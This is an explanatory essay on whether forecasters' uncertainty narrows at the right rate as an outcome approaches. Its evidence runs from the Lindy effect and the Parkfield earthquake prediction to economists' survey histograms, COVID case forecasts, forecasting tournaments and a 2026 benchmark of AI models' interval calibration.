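People often discuss widening intervals as the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have more time left. The event here is an ending, such as a book going out of print. In the effect's strict form, the chance that something's total lifetime exceeds k times its present age is 1/k, so the median remaining time equals the present age. The 80% interval for the remaining time then runs from one-ninth of the present age to nine times that age. For a book that has been in print for ten years, this is 1.1 to 90 years. If the book is still in print ten years later, the interval is 2.2 to 180 years, twice as wide.

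Ord shows that a constant but unknown hazard rate can lead to this rule. If every rate from zero up to some maximum is equally likely beforehand, the median remaining time approaches the time elapsed. Ord also distinguishes the effect as a fact about lifespans, which anyone can check by measuring them, from the effect as a fact about what a forecaster should believe when she knows little. The second version depends on what else she knows, and a good record of similar things can remove it.

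The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived similar intervals from a different argument. If we come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95% of that life, so its remaining life should be between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. Gott tested this on the 44 plays running on Broadway on the day his paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within their intervals. The intervals were also right for 94% of 313 world leaders, assuming that those still in office would leave by the age of 100.

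These are good results for coverage, but the intervals are enormous. For a person aged 40, Gott's method gives a remaining life of between 1 and 1,560 years. Life tables suggest that 96% of people will die within their 95% intervals, but this figure is an average over all ages, and the errors at each age are large. A one-year-old's interval ends at age 40, which most people outlive. Using the life tables directly gives much narrower intervals, which shrink through adult life. The Lindy rule is therefore a reasonable starting point for a forecaster who knows only how long she has waited, but it doesn't justify ignoring other information she could have looked up.

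Where many children die young, a baby's expected remaining life grows with each month survived. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) shows that a standard formula for falling infant mortality also exactly describes a group of children with different constant risks, in which those at highest risk tend to die first. Real infants also grow stronger as they age, and mortality figures alone can't separate that effect from the early deaths of those at highest risk.

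### The objection that forecasters could postpone forever

Even if an interval can rightly widen each time a predicted date passes, a forecaster can't postpone the event indefinitely without ever being wrong. An earthquake forecast for Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault in California, shows why. According to the US Geological Survey, earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In 1985 the seismologists William Bakun and Allan Lindh predicted another around 1988, with a 95% probability that it would come by the end of 1992, but it didn't come until 2004.

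The interval was narrow partly because the forecasters trusted the earthquake cycle to be regular. *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993) notes that they had left out the 1934 earthquake, which didn't fit the cycle. They also used a two-sided interval that included years before 1985, which had already passed without an earthquake. If they had put the whole 5% probability outside the interval at the late end, the interval would have closed in October 1991. Under a model of regular earthquakes, the quiet years should have narrowed the forecast and made its failure clearer.

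An alternative to the regular cycle is a constant hazard rate of one earthquake every 22 years, the historical average. The chance of no earthquake from 1985 to the end of 1992 was 5% under the regular cycle and about 70% under the constant rate. A forecaster should therefore have cut her 1985 odds on the regular cycle by a factor of 14 by 1993. If she had started at 90%, she would have ended at 39%, and her 80% interval would have widened from less than ten years to nearly forty. This widening would have been correct only because she no longer relied mainly on the model that gave her the narrow interval. Jackson and Kagan (2006) conclude in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that the prediction failed and that a simple null hypothesis could account for the eventual earthquake.

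An interval that stays narrow while its dates keep moving is a better sign that a forecaster is postponing without learning than one that widens. A forecaster who says every year that there is a 90% chance of the event within ten years moves her interval forward without changing its width. That would be right only if she were certain that the hazard rate was about 0.23 per year. At that rate, the chance that the event takes more than 20 years is 1%. Long before 20 years had passed, she should have considered that the rate might be lower, which would have widened her interval.

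A forecaster can be scored before the event happens, because each yes/no forecast contained in her date forecast resolves when its deadline passes. For an earthquake at Parkfield by the end of 1992, the prediction of 95% had a squared error of 0.90, while the constant rate implied about 30%, for a squared error of 0.09. One such result could be bad luck, but with many independent questions like the exponential example, about 39% of the events should happen within five years. If only 10% do, the forecaster's hazard rates are too high, even if she revised each forecast sensibly afterwards.

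Forecasters can also name signs that should appear before the event. At least two of the earlier Parkfield earthquakes followed large foreshocks, and there was evidence that the fault had crept before the 1966 earthquake. *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (Michael and Langbein, 1993) reports that the area had 28 observational networks by 1993. A forecaster could give an interval for how much the fault will creep by a certain date, and this interval should narrow in the usual way because the lead time is known. Such a forecast helps only if rival models imply different answers. The crew looking for the wreck, for example, could sink dummy targets and count how many the sonar detects. If it detects them all, further empty strips suggest that the wreck is outside the search area. If it misses half, the ship may already have passed over the wreck, and the crew has reason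 to search the same seabed again.

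## Economic and epidemic forecasts: stated uncertainty compared with actual errors

Next year's economic growth has a known date, unlike the next earthquake, so economists' intervals for it should narrow on average as that date approaches. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters provides a long record for checking whether they do. It began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. Every quarter about 30 economists, many of them at banks and forecasting firms, forecast US output and prices. They give a single best guess, called a point forecast, and also a histogram. The Philadelphia Fed divides growth or inflation rates into ranges called bins, and each economist gives a probability for each bin. In May 2024, for example, they gave on average a 40% chance that one measure of inflation would be between 2.5% and 2.9% that year.

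The histograms cover the current year and the next, so an economist who answers every survey forecasts growth in 2010 eight times. The first forecast comes in the first quarter of 2009, eight quarters ahead, and the last in the fourth quarter of 2010, one quarter ahead.

### Stated uncertainty falls too slowly

Clements compared stated uncertainty with realised error from 1983 to 2010 in the working paper that became *Forecast uncertainty—ex Ante and ex Post* (2014). To measure stated uncertainty, he fitted a smooth curve to each economist's histogram, took the curve's standard deviation, and averaged over economists and years. Realised error in the table is the standard deviation of the errors in the economists' average point forecast. Both are in percentage points, and the error ratios are calculated from their squares.

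| Quarters ahead | Growth: stated | Growth: realised | Growth: error ratio | Inflation: stated | Inflation: realised | Inflation: error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.01 | 1.60 | 2.5 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 1.55 | 2.5 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.39 | 2.1 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.14 | 1.7 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
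| 3 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The economists' stated uncertainty shrank as the outcome approached, but much more slowly than their errors did. From eight quarters ahead to one quarter ahead, the typical error for growth fell by more than 80%, while stated uncertainty fell by just over half. The economists therefore went from being overconfident about growth to being underconfident. In the fourth quarter of the year, an interval of about half a percentage point either side of the average forecast would have contained 95% of growth outcomes, but their histograms implied about one point either side. For inflation, stated uncertainty was too high at every lead time by this measure, and one quarter ahead it was about two and a half times the realised error.

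For growth forecasts, most of the gap between stated uncertainty and actual error develops between five and two quarters ahead. Actual error falls by two-thirds over those nine months, as the early quarters that matter most for the annual figure become known, but stated uncertainty falls by only 28%.

The table compares the errors of the average forecast with the uncertainty in individual economists' histograms. This is a little unfair to the economists, because an average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than any one of them. Clements therefore also calculated the errors of individual economists, including any steady bias. Using those errors raises the ratio for inflation from 0.78 to about 1.3 at eight quarters ahead, so individuals were slightly overconfident about inflation too at that distance. At one quarter ahead, the ratio rises only from 0.16 to 0.21.

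### Two best guesses from the same economist

The underconfidence close to the outcome depends on where the interval is centred. Each economist gives two best guesses, the point forecast and the centre of the histogram, and they sometimes differ. Clements drew 50% intervals around each, using the widths implied by the histograms. One quarter ahead, the intervals around the point forecasts contained 90% of inflation outcomes, while those around the histogram centres contained 53%, very close to the intended 50%.

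So the histograms were about as wide as they needed to be, given how inaccurate their centres were. The same economists had already written a more accurate best guess elsewhere on the form. They may have been less accurate with the histograms because they put less work into them. *Are professional forecasters Bayesian?* (Manzan, 2021) cites a survey of the panel in which 17 economists said they produced histograms only for the Philadelphia Fed, and only eight said they used them in their own analysis.

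For anyone using the survey, the late intervals are still too wide, because most people will take the point forecast as the best guess. But the economists may never have asked themselves how accurate their point forecasts were, so the wide intervals don't show that they thought carefully about that accuracy and underrated it.

For growth forecasts made more than a year ahead, the choice of centre hardly matters, since the economists' 90% intervals contained between 60% and 65% of outcomes with either one. Correcting each economist's average bias raised this to at most 68%, so misplaced intervals explain only a small part of the overconfidence at this range.

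### How coarse bins affect the answers

The bins can also make economists look less sure than they are. They were two percentage points wide for both growth and inflation in the 1980s, and one point wide from 1992. If an economist is certain that inflation will fall in a particular one-point bin, the usual method fits a triangle over that bin, with a standard deviation of 0.20. That is more than the realised error of 0.19 one quarter ahead. For a two-point bin, the standard deviation is 0.41. Even if every economist had put 100% on a single bin in every fourth-quarter survey, average stated uncertainty between 1983 and 2010 would have been about 0.27. The actual average was 0.48, so this minimum accounts for some of the apparent underconfidence but not all of it.

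In 2014, the Philadelphia Fed created something close to an experiment when it halved the width of its survey's inflation bins from one percentage point to half a point. An economist with a definite distribution in mind should have spread the same probabilities over about twice as many bins. But *Survey design and professional forecasters* (Knüppel and Pavlova, 2026) reports that the average number of bins used rose only from four to five, and measured uncertainty fell by about a third. The bins did not change for the survey's two inflation measures that exclude food and energy, and stated uncertainty about those measures showed no break in 2014. The economists are therefore unlikely to have suddenly become surer about inflation.

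This is a serious problem for any claim about the level of economists' confidence. If a new form can cut the standard deviation by a third, it can also more than double the error ratio without anyone changing their mind about inflation. The problem is smaller for the rate of narrowing, because the Philadelphia Fed uses the same bins for this year and next year. Knüppel and Pavlova estimated the effect of the 2014 change separately at all eight lead times and could not reject that it was the same at each. If it was the same, different bins would multiply every stated standard deviation by a similar factor, and uncertainty would still fall by about the same proportion between eight quarters ahead and one.

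Knüppel and Pavlova also compared stated uncertainty with errors for 1983 to 2024, after adjusting the histograms to a common bin width of one point. They measured each economist's errors from the centre of the histogram and excluded growth in 2020 and inflation in 2022 as extreme. They then calculated the bin width at which stated uncertainty would match the errors. Those widths imply error ratios of about 3.0 for growth and 2.2 for inflation at eight quarters, close to 1 for both at three quarters, and 1.3 for growth and 1.1 for inflation at one quarter.

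By this measure, economists are overconfident a year or more ahead and roughly right at shorter horizons. Clements's figures, which compare the histograms with point forecasts, make them look underconfident in the last few quarters. The two measures give different error ratios in those quarters, for the reason already given, but both ratios fall a long way as the outcome approaches, so stated uncertainty shrinks too slowly whichever best guess we use.

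Knüppel and Pavlova suggest giving economists wider bins for distant forecasts, with widths of 2 to 2.5 points at eight quarters ahead and 1 point in the last three quarters. Because economists tend to fill in a similar number of bins, this should bring their average stated uncertainty into line with their errors, but it would not make them better at judging their own accuracy.

### A few bad years

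In *A Bayesian Approach to Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*, Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro studied the histograms from 1982 to 2022 with a method that relies less on an assumed shape for each economist's distribution. Del Negro reports on Liberty Street Economics that the error ratios for both growth and inflation were two to four between two years and one year ahead, and below 1 at less than four quarters.

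The estimates for long lead times are very uncertain. The 90% bands for growth lie wholly above 1 only at lead times of more than six quarters, and the bands for inflation include 1 at every lead time. Excluding the pandemic does not change the general pattern, but the size of the overconfidence at long lead times depends on which years are included, especially for inflation.

The bands are wide because a few terrible years account for much of the total squared error. In Knüppel and Pavlova's data, the average squared error for growth four quarters ahead is 0.77 without 2020 and 1.44 with it, so one year out of 42 nearly doubles the figure. One quarter ahead, including 2020 makes no difference, because by then the economists knew about the pandemic. Clements's results for growth depend similarly on the financial crisis. Without the surveys from 2007 onwards, the error ratio at eight quarters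 falls from 2.5 to about 1.4, while the typical error at one quarter barely changes.

The crises should count when judging whether economists are well calibrated, because a wide interval is supposed to allow for a crisis that nobody foresees. But the record contains only a few crises, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the right error ratio to expect two years ahead is 1.5 or 3. The evidence that economists narrow their histograms too slowly is firmer, because it appears with and without the crisis years.

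### Intervals built from past errors

If economists judge their own accuracy poorly, a simple alternative is to keep their point forecasts and replace their histograms with intervals based on past errors. When Krüger and Plett tried this for US inflation, the survey intervals were much wider than the error-based ones and scored worse. The difference was smaller for growth from 1981 to 2022. The survey's 80% intervals again covered 86% of outcomes and averaged 2.97 points wide, compared with 2.26 for the error-based intervals. Their interval score was also worse, at 4.48 against 4.07.

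The error-based intervals have most of their advantage at short lead times. Krüger and Plett tested each lead time separately and found that these intervals did significantly better at the three shortest lead times for growth and at four of the five shortest for inflation. They found no significant difference at the other lead times. Each test uses only 36 to 42 years of data. Some versions of the test give weaker evidence for growth, but the inflation result holds in all of them.

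Averaging economists' histograms can make the survey intervals too long. If one economist is sure that growth will be 1% and another is sure that it will be 3%, the averaged histogram is wide even though neither is uncertain. This can't explain Clements's results, because he averaged the individual standard deviations, not the histograms. Krüger and Plett addressed the problem by averaging the economists' 10th and 90th percentiles instead. For growth, this cut the average width to 2.35 points, nearly as short as the error-based intervals, and brought coverage to 79%, but the interval score got slightly worse, at 4.58. The intervals now had a sensible average length and the right coverage, but they were still too wide on some occasions and too narrow or badly placed on others.

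The comparison gives the error-based intervals an advantage, because Krüger and Plett calculated each year's intervals from the errors in all the other years, including later ones. A forecaster in 1985 would have had very little data and could not have known the errors of the 1990s. The error-based intervals also surround the economists' point forecasts, which are better centred than the histograms, so some of the improvement probably comes from the intervals' location rather than their width.

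The mechanical method's advantage is modest, since it uses the economists' own best guess. It improves only on their estimates of how far off that guess will be, most clearly in the final year, when the typical error is small and stable enough to look up.

### Whether individual economists update as Bayesians would

The average could hide many economists who narrow their ranges properly. Manzan followed individual forecasters through the year in the US survey from 1992 to 2013 and in a similar European Central Bank survey from 1999 to 2013. About 60 people answer the European survey each quarter and, according to *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024), they choose their probabilities mostly by judgement. Manzan used only regular participants, 32 in the US and 35 in Europe.

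Manzan compared them with a simple model of Bayesian learning, in which both the forecast and the news have bell-shaped errors of known size. In this model, the forecast's new precision (1 divided by the variance) is its old precision plus the precision of the news. For example, an economist with a standard deviation of 1 point has a precision of 1. If she receives news with a precision of 3, her precision rises to 4 and her standard deviation falls to 0.5. Useless news has a precision of zero and leaves her uncertainty unchanged. Because precision can't be negative, news never makes her less sure in this model.

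Economists often became less sure from one quarter to the next. A test at the 5% level rejected the model for 45% of the US economists' growth forecasts and 62% of their inflation forecasts. For the euro area, the figures were 74% for growth and 77% for inflation.

Bins are again part of the explanation. On 30 October 2003, the US government reported that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 7.2% in the third quarter, a startlingly good figure. Of the 20 economists who answered the survey both before and after the news, 13 stated more uncertainty about growth in 2003 afterwards. Some had previously put 100% on growth of 2% to 3%, and now divided their probability between that bin and the next one up. But an economist who had moved her range from 2–3% to 2.5–3.5% would have had to do the same, though her range was no wider. (The standard deviation of the averaged histogram fell from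 0.80 to 0.68 over the same period, so the average moved in the opposite direction to most of the individuals.)

In early 2009, the European survey's lowest bin for growth was "below −1%", and the economists put an average of about 70% of their probability there. Researchers usually treat such an open bin as if it were no wider than its neighbours, which made the economists look very certain during a financial crisis. The European Central Bank then added bins down to −6%, and measured uncertainty rose sharply. Manzan corrected for this by reconstructing the histograms around the point forecasts. Many increases in uncertainty remained, even among economists who had used more than two bins in the previous quarter.

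The remaining increases tended to follow surprising data, whether good or bad. Variance can never rise in Manzan's model because it assumes the forecaster knows how unpredictable the economy is. But an economist who doesn't know whether a crisis has begun can rightly become less sure when the data point to one. Manzan's test therefore rules out only one simple kind of Bayesian updating, and the economists may still have been updating sensibly. Manzan thinks they underestimate uncertainty at first and correct it when the data surprise them, which fits the early overconfidence in the US survey.

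A more direct test is whether economists make larger errors when they state more uncertainty. *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) reports this test for the US survey from 1982 to 2022. If economists judged their uncertainty correctly, their errors should be 50% larger on average when they state 50% more uncertainty. For forecasts made more than five quarters ahead, stated uncertainty had no detectable relationship with the size of errors for growth and a weak one for inflation. At three quarters or less, the results were consistent with the full 50% increase. The results were similar when the analysis used only changes in each economist's stated uncertainty over time.

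So economists can't tell two years ahead that a turbulent period is coming, but they recognise one when they are in it. They can do this and still be underconfident at short lead times, because intervals that are always twice as wide as they should be can still widen at the right moments. Evidence is mixed on whether more confident economists are more accurate. Clements ranked 23 regular participants by stated uncertainty and by accuracy, and found little sign that the two rankings were related at any lead time. For inflation at long lead times, the more confident economists tended to be less accurate.

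### Why the histograms narrow slowly

Clements suggests that economists overlook the carry-over effect. If so, they must overlook it only when they fill in the histogram, because their point forecasts improve sharply as soon as the early quarters become known. This could happen if they calculate the point forecast with a model but fill in the histogram by hand.

The 2014 change suggests a simpler explanation. Economists may habitually spread their probability over a similar number of bins regardless of lead time, as they seem to do regardless of bin width. An economist who used four bins in January might use three or four in October, when one or two would be enough. Nobody has shown that this is the main cause, but it would explain why stated uncertainty about inflation barely changes for most of the two years and why the late histograms look so wide beside the point forecasts. Weak incentives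 would make the habit harder to break, since few of the economists use their histograms for anything else.

Neither explanation accounts for the overconfidence about growth two years ahead. For that, Liberty Street Economics cites the economists Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann, who found that forecasters disagree more at long lead times and traced this to differences in their models and prior beliefs. With little data about the target year, an economist has to rely on a model. If she takes the model for granted, her histogram will include the shocks it allows for but not the chance that it is wrong. As data come in, the choice of model matters less and this source of overconfidence fades.

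If this is right, the ranges narrow slowly because of two separate errors, one that makes distant ranges too narrow and another that keeps near ones too wide, so a single correction factor would not fix both.

### Epidemic forecasts

Forecasts of COVID-19 cases show that people can also be badly overconfident at short lead times. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts every week for one to four weeks ahead, so each week's case count was forecast four times. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the forecasts of 24 teams. The share of 95% intervals that contained the actual count fell below 50% while cases were rising in the winter of 2020 and in the later Delta and Omicron waves.

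The difference from economics comes partly from what is being forecast. One quarter before the end of the year, an economist has data on most of the output that goes into the annual figure, while an epidemic forecaster one week ahead has seen none of the cases she is predicting. Her errors also compound. If she expects cases to stay at 1,000 a week when they are in fact doubling every two weeks, she will be about 400 too low one week ahead and 3,000 too low four weeks ahead. An interval based on quiet periods will miss by a wide margin at both horizons.

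The low coverage applies to periods of rapid growth, and coverage averaged over the whole pandemic would be higher. The millions of individual forecasts are also not independent, because the same few waves passed through every state. As with the economists' long-range forecasts, how overconfident the forecasters appear depends on a few turning points.

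## Forecasting tournaments: calibration and updating as questions near resolution

Forecasting tournaments give people more reason to keep a forecast up to date than the economists' quarterly survey does. The organisers publish each question with a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer. Participants enter a probability and can change it whenever they like. The organisers score each forecast for every day until the participant replaces it or the question resolves. A participant's answers to one question therefore form a series of fixed-event forecasts.

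Much of the research uses a forecasting tournament on world politics that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 344 of the questions, 227 of which had a yes/no answer. One was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. IARPA tried to avoid questions about events with a chance below 10% or above 90%, so most were hard to predict.

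Organisers like yes/no questions because each forecast is a single probability that anyone can check against the outcome. They also suit research on updating, since the probability gives both the best guess and the variance. Researchers studying updating on a numeric question would need a new range from each participant at every revision.

The series that most people look at on Metaculus is the community prediction, which Metaculus' *FAQ* describes as a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. It can move when new people submit forecasts, even if nobody has changed their mind.

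### Confidence and accuracy rise together

Moore and colleagues analyzed 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people over three years. They compared the probability forecasters gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often such outcomes happened. On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure and were right 63.3% of the time. As a question's closing date approached, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate, so the small gap between them persisted. Like Anna in the invented example, these forecasters had the right rate but the wrong level, though their error in level was far smaller than hers.

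It is not clear why the tournament forecasters did so much better than the economists. Among people working alone, an hour of training cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0, and the benefit lasted for the whole forecasting year. People who had both training and a team to discuss questions with had a gap of only 0.7 points. But even untrained people working alone were fairly well calibrated from the start. Regular feedback was probably not the main reason, because they did not improve with years of experience.

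A minority of forecasters also narrowed their uncertainty too soon, though this hardly shows in the average. In 7.8% of forecasts, people said they were 100% sure, but they were right only 84% of the time. Forecasts made with 95% confidence were right 90% of the time. Extreme forecasts were least accurate when people made them early in a question's life.

Part of what forecasters learn is that time has passed. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 481 questions from all four years of the tournament. Timing mattered for 92% of them, usually because they asked whether something would happen by a certain date. In 73% of all 481 questions, timing mattered and the status quo held.

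Suppose a forecaster gives a president a 25% chance of losing office within 26 weeks, and thinks the risk is the same every week. If he is still in office, she should lower the chance to 13% at the halfway point and to 2% with two weeks left. If she still gave 25% with two weeks left, she would be implying that the weekly risk had become 13 times as high. She can therefore justifiably become more confident without reading any other news. An economist who stops reading the news has no such reason to narrow her range for growth. Tournament forecasters' confidence may have risen in line with their accuracy partly because they could update so much based on the time remaining.

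### More movement than learning

Augenblick and Rabin tested the same tournament differently, using 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 people on 291 events. They compared belief movement, measured by squared changes in probability, with the fall in uncertainty. The two should be equal on average. Most forecasters did not return to enter 0% or 100% once the answer was known, so Augenblick and Rabin added the outcome as a final step. Movement averaged 0.082 per change, while uncertainty fell by an average of 0.068, which gives the 20% excess already mentioned.

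The final jump to the outcome doesn't explain the excess movement, which rises to 32% when that step is excluded. Luck alone doesn't explain it either, because people with a lot of excess movement in the first half of a year tended to have a lot in the second half too. The correlation was 0.23 across all forecasters and 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of forecasts.

Random errors in the reported numbers would also create extra movement, since a number that is too high today will tend to fall tomorrow. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that to explain the whole excess, the errors would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points when the forecaster's true belief is 50%. Even if everyone rounded to the nearest ten points, the rounding error would have a standard deviation of only about three points and would account for roughly one-eighth of the excess. If people's answers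 did vary by 13 points for no reason, that would itself be a flaw in their forecasting, as well as a problem for researchers.

Forecasters can be well calibrated and still move too much. Augenblick and Rabin explain this with an extreme case, a forecaster who remembers only the latest piece of evidence. If she starts at 50% and gets a clue every week that is right 75% of the time, her forecast after the first clue is always either 75% or 25%. The outcomes she gives a 75% chance happen 75% of the time, and her error ratio is 1 at every lead time. But after the first clue her uncertainty stays the same until the answer comes out, while every switch between 75% and 25% adds 0.25 to her movement. Calibration compares each forecast only with the outcome, so it can't show that she is ignoring earlier clues.

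Real forecasters could produce a 20% excess of movement with much smaller faults. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who start at 50%, receive 20 clues of this kind, and then learn the answer. Those who gave each new clue 15% too much weight had 16% too much movement. Those who gave their earlier beliefs 5% too little weight at each step had 14% too much. Overreacting to news narrows people's uncertainty too much, while forgetting old evidence narrows it too little. Movement alone doesn't show which fault is present. The slight overconfidence that Moore and colleagues found fits overreaction better than forgetting.

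A good part of the excess could also come from a few people who were certain too early, rather than from a general habit of overreacting. Someone at 100% has no uncertainty left to reduce, so if the answer turns out to be no, the whole movement of 1 is excess. If 7.8% of forecasts express certainty and 16% of those are wrong, they could add up to 0.012 to the average excess per change, which is most of the 0.014 that Augenblick and Rabin found. The true contribution is probably smaller, because someone who is sure may enter 100% several times and be surprised only once.

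Forecasts can also move too little. The baseball website Fangraphs estimates each team's chance of winning after every play by looking up how often teams in similar positions won over the previous ten years or so. In a 2008 game, a home run raised the San Diego Padres' chance from 26.8% to 59.6%. Across 11,753 games, Augenblick and Rabin found 7% less movement than uncertainty reduction. One possible reason is that the game had changed. If teams with a late lead now win more often than they used to, estimates based on the old records will be too close to 50%.

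### Small updates and good first guesses

Atanasov and colleagues studied which updating habits are associated with accuracy. Their main sample was 515 people who worked alone and updated on at least ten questions. On average, they made two forecasts per question, an initial forecast and one update of about 20 percentage points. The tournament's best performers, whom the organisers called superforecasters and put into teams, made about five forecasts per question, with updates averaging 11 points.

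Atanasov and colleagues measured forecasters' updating habits on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half, so that luck on a question could not affect both. They scored accuracy as twice the squared error, which gives 0.5 to someone who always answers 50%. Forecasters who made frequent, small updates averaged 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made infrequent, large ones.

Forecasters who made small updates were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. In the last third of a question's life, update size had no clear relationship with accuracy. Forecasters who updated often made first forecasts that were no better than anyone else's, but their last forecasts were much better. Frequent updating is therefore the habit most relevant to how uncertainty narrows as the deadline approaches.

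Making smaller updates does not by itself make a forecaster more accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated people's final forecasts with every update 30% smaller, scores got up to 4% worse. Making the updates 20–30% larger improved scores by 0.3%, and 65% of people would have done better with larger updates. By this measure, forecasters reacted slightly too little to news.

This is compatible with the finding that forecasters moved too much, which Atanasov and colleagues also confirmed in their own sample, because someone can update too little overall and still move too much along the way. Suppose the evidence justifies a fall from 40% to 15%, and a forecaster goes up to 60% before coming down to 20%. She has stopped short of 15%, but her movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is 0.20, more than three times the 0.06 of a direct fall. A first forecast that is too extreme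 has a similar effect, since the later correction adds movement even if it doesn't go far enough.

Excess movement was concentrated among people who made large updates. Over a whole question, their movement exceeded their starting uncertainty by 0.074 on average. Starting uncertainty can't be higher than 0.25, so this is an excess of about 30% or more. For people who made small updates, the figure was close to zero, at 0.006. The difference is partly built into the measure, which squares each change and so gives large updates more weight. It still suggests that the 20% average combines people who update about right with others whose forecasts move far too much.

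Forecasters who often re-entered their previous forecast also did worse. On a question with a deadline, a forecaster who confirms the same probability month after month is implicitly raising her estimate of the hazard rate, perhaps without realising it.

### Why long and short questions don't mix

The Good Judgment Project's questions were mostly short, with a median duration of 81 days in the data that Atanasov and colleagues used. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by niplav, covers lead times from one day to ten years. It uses about 44,000 forecasts by individuals on PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record predictions, and about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus, which are successive values of the community prediction.

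Lead time was almost unrelated to accuracy in the pooled data. Its correlation with squared error was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. When niplav compared whole questions, those open for longer had slightly more accurate forecasts on PredictionBook (a correlation of −0.05) and showed no clear difference on Metaculus. Only comparisons between forecasts of the same question showed the expected pattern, with later forecasts generally more accurate than earlier ones on both sites.

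The comparisons disagree because people ask different kinds of questions about the distant future than about the near future. A question open for two years may be about whether a stable government will fall, while one open for a month may be about a close vote. The squared errors below are invented.

| | Two years ahead | One month ahead | One day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, open for two years | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
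| Hard question, open for one month | – | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Average of all forecasts | 0.09 | 0.145 | 0.085 |

Forecasts of both questions improve as the lead time gets shorter, but the average error is higher one month ahead than two years ahead because the hard question enters the data only in the last month. The bottom row alone could therefore suggest that people forecast better two years ahead, and that their uncertainty should grow as the outcome approaches. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to follow the same questions through every lead time, as Moore and colleagues did when they tracked confidence over each question's life.

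Because niplav could use only questions that had already resolved, the sample of questions with distant deadlines is biased. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve yes early but usually can't resolve no until the deadline. The sample will therefore include too many events that came sooner than expected, and forecasters who gave sensible low probabilities will look worse than they are.

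These data are also of very little use for estimating how far ahead people can forecast. niplav fitted curves to estimate the lead time at which forecasts become no better than chance. The estimates ranged from less than a day to 10²¹ years, depending on the curve and the comparison.

Even the comparison within questions shows only that forecasts improve, not whether confidence rises at the right rate. The Good Judgment Project's comparison of confidence with accuracy is much better evidence about the rate, though it covers months instead of years.

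### Ranges for numbers and dates

Metaculus users also give ranges for numeric and date questions, so it should be possible to test directly how fast their intervals narrow. One could take the 80% interval on each numeric question at, say, 12 months, six months and one month before resolution, and compare how often the outcome fell inside it at each point. No one seems to have published such a test. niplav's analysis leaves out questions with ranges, and the Good Judgment Project's forecasters gave probabilities for listed outcomes.

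The evidence that tournament forecasters reduce their uncertainty at about the right rate therefore comes almost entirely from yes/no questions that were open for a few months. It may not apply to ranges, where a forecaster has to judge the width separately from the best guess. The economists judged the width badly even though their point forecasts improved quickly.

Date questions would need a different test, because sorting the forecasts by lead time would make even a perfect forecaster look badly calibrated. In the earlier example of a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, the correct 80% interval for the remaining time is always 1.1 to 23 years. Coverage would therefore be 0% for forecasts made in the last year before the event, because the event comes sooner than the interval allows, and 100% for those made between 1.1 and 23 years before it.

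Grouping date forecasts by how long before the event they were made is a mistake, because forecasters didn't know when the event would happen. Researchers should instead group them by how long the question had been open, and include questions where the event still hasn't happened. A milder version of the problem affects yes/no questions that close as soon as the event occurs. The last forecasts before a surprise will look overconfident, even if nobody could have known that the question was about to close.

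### AI forecasters

By 2026, the best AI systems could compete with the best human forecasters, but their intervals were still too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 AI models on 1,000 numeric questions drawn from the news, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. The models could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% interval for each answer. No model's intervals contained the correct answer 90% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by xAI's Grok 4 at 76.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%.

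If the errors were normally distributed, these figures would imply an error ratio of about 1.7 for the best model and 3.6 for the worst. That is roughly the range found for economists forecasting growth two years ahead, but the questions are too different to compare closely. Newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company, and more recent models have since replaced the leaders. Qin and Andriushchenko did not ask people the same questions, so the results don't show whether a good human forecaster would have done better.

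Some of the misses may reflect a failure to find or rely on published figures, rather than a failure of forecasting. Two of the three sample questions that Qin and Andriushchenko print are about figures that were public before the forecasting period began in September 2025. One is the death toll of an Air India crash in June 2025, and the other is a climate finance target that governments agreed in 2024.

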